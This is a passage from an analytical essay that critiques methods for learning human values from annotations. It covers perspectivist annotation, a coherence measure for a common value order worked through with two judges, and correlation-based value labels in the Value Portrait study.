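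Sirotkina proposes recording who the annotators are. She trained a program on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. The program predicts which social and political groups will rate a new image more favourably than others will. Which groups disagree varies from image to image, so a team that records only its annotators' party may miss a difference by gender.

A team also needs to be able to link each judge's answers. Judge A gave the equal split 9 and shares by hours 4, while judge B gave them 3 and 9. If we publish only the list of scores for each division, without showing who gave which score, the same numbers could come from a generous judge who gave both divisions 9 and a strict one who gave them 3 and 4. Those two would differ mainly in strictness, whereas A and B rank the divisions in opposite orders.

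Critics can object that a distribution preserves mistakes along with perspectives. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that annotators also disagree because they misread the guidelines or stop paying attention. Sirotkina accepts that people applying strong perspectivism can mistake noise for perspective, and recommends the approach for evaluations but not for facts. A harm score usually contains both evaluations and facts. A team that kept every count of Dartmouth's fouls would have recorded the Princeton students' high counts as a perspective, even if those counts were wrong.

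Part of the reply is to separate differences that persist from those that don't. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) bases its account of disagreement on the distinction between systematic and random variation, since a program can learn only the systematic kind. But persistence doesn't make an answer legitimate, since a Princeton student might count just as many fouls next week. It is safer to establish the facts first, where possible, and then ask people to judge them.

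Sirotkina describes strong perspectivism as the view that several answers can be valid and that correctness is relative to a group. A team can keep all the answers without holding this view, because keeping an answer doesn't imply that it is correct. The proposal is compatible with all four premises but doesn't depend on any of them.

### One order for a whole society

An engineer who wants a single set of scores can at least measure how badly it fits. In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a measure called coherence. Each person compares pairs of actions and says which does better on a value. We then count how often each person's answers differ from a proposed common order:

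coherence = 1 − (1 ÷ n) × Σ_j d_j

Here n is the number of people and d_j is the share of pairs that person j orders differently from the common order. Judge A ranks the three divisions in the order equal, hours, need, and Judge B ranks them in the order hours, need, equal. Suppose the common order is hours, equal, need.

| Pair | Fairer in the common order | Fairer according to A | Fairer according to B |
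|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and equal | Hours | Equal | Hours |
| Equal and need | Equal | Equal | Need |
| Hours and need | Hours | Hours | Hours |

Each judge departs from the common order on one pair in three, so coherence is 1 − (1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 2/3. No other order does better, but A's and B's own rankings do equally well, so maximizing coherence gives us no reason to prefer a compromise to adopting one judge's ranking. A score of 2/3 is also less impressive than it sounds, because every common order would score 1/2 even if the two judges' rankings were exactly opposite.

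In a larger group, the majority's reading prevails. If 90 people rank the divisions as A does and 10 rank them as B does, A's ranking has a coherence of 0.93, which looks like near-consensus even though the 10 put A's favourite last. If we explain their choices with A's scores, we will mistake their idea of fairness for indifference to fairness or concern for something else.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that some common order comes close to a coherence of 1, but their experiments don't test this. They simulated 15 firefighters who had to balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what, and 28 drivers who valued achievement, safety and comfort. They gave every agent within each simulation the same underlying scores. The scores their program learned reached coherences of 0.95 and 0.97 for the firefighters and between 0.75 and 0.89 for the drivers. Because the agents agreed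 by design, the shortfall from 1 comes from the program's errors and doesn't measure human disagreement.

The group's earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used real choices by 388 train travellers in Switzerland, but the researchers again supplied the scores. They treated a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains, and nobody had asked the travellers what they found comfortable. The program reached a coherence of 1, which means it reproduced the researchers' definitions.

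In 28 per cent of cases, a route was better on only one of the two counts, and the researchers let the program set which route counted as more comfortable. When the program fitted one set of weights to all the travellers, comfort got a weight of nearly 1. The researchers suspect that this freedom in scoring comfort led to the high weight. If so, the comfort score absorbed other reasons for choosing a train, and the weight doesn't show that the Swiss care about little besides comfort.

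In the method's defence, low coherence reveals the misfit, and a team that finds it could look for groups with different scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest scores specific to each agent for future work. As it stands, the method keeps all four premises as approximations. Comparisons by real people who weight their values differently would be a good test of the first three.

### Labels from correlations

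Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, label a text by the values of the people who agree with it, rather than asking annotators which value it expresses. They collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an online forum or an advice columnist, and had a language model write five answers to each. Then 681 people, about 46 per answer, rated how similar the answers were to their own thoughts and filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. An answer is labelled "tradition" if people who care more about tradition agree with it more, provided the correlation is stronger than 0.3 and statistically significant.

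The reasoning is the same as for the slopes in the experiments by Ponizovskiy and colleagues, where a steeper slope meant a higher score.

These labels differ greatly from the ones annotators choose. When Han and colleagues tested items from two older collections, only 5 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other matched their original labels. They conclude that the other labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes. Even when they had a language model write answers to express a particular value, only 11.25 per cent correlated with that value.

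Bias is one possible explanation, and widespread agreement is another. Most annotators would label the advice to comfort a crying child as benevolence, but nearly everybody agrees with it, including people who rank benevolence low. That leaves hardly any variation in the ratings to correlate with anything, so the advice gets no label, and the missing correlation is only weak evidence that the value is absent.

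Chance can also produce labels. The 520 answers and ten values give 5,200 correlations, of which 549 met the researchers' criterion. With 46 raters per answer, roughly 220 would have met it even if no answer were related to any value. Language models did respond consistently to answers with the same label (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96), which is evidence against most labels being due to chance. But differences in how readily the models agree with anything would also raise alpha.

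Han and colleagues can reply that they want to measure which values a language model favours, not to describe actions. That requires items that separate people who hold a value from people who don't, and psychologists choose questionnaire items in the same way. Advice that everybody accepts would be useless for this, however benevolent. This is a good defence of the questionnaire, but it doesn't make the correlation a measure of an action's value content.

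The method drops the third premise, since no annotator has to read a score. It still relies on the other three, because it treats differences in approval as differences in how much people care about a value. Suppose half of a town shares A's idea of fairness and the other half shares B's. In A's half, the people who care most about fairness favor the equal split most, and in B's half they oppose it most. The two trends cancel out, so the equal split gets no fairness label even though the whole town is arguing about its fairness. A team could calculate the correlation for each half separately, but it would first have to ask people what they consider fair.
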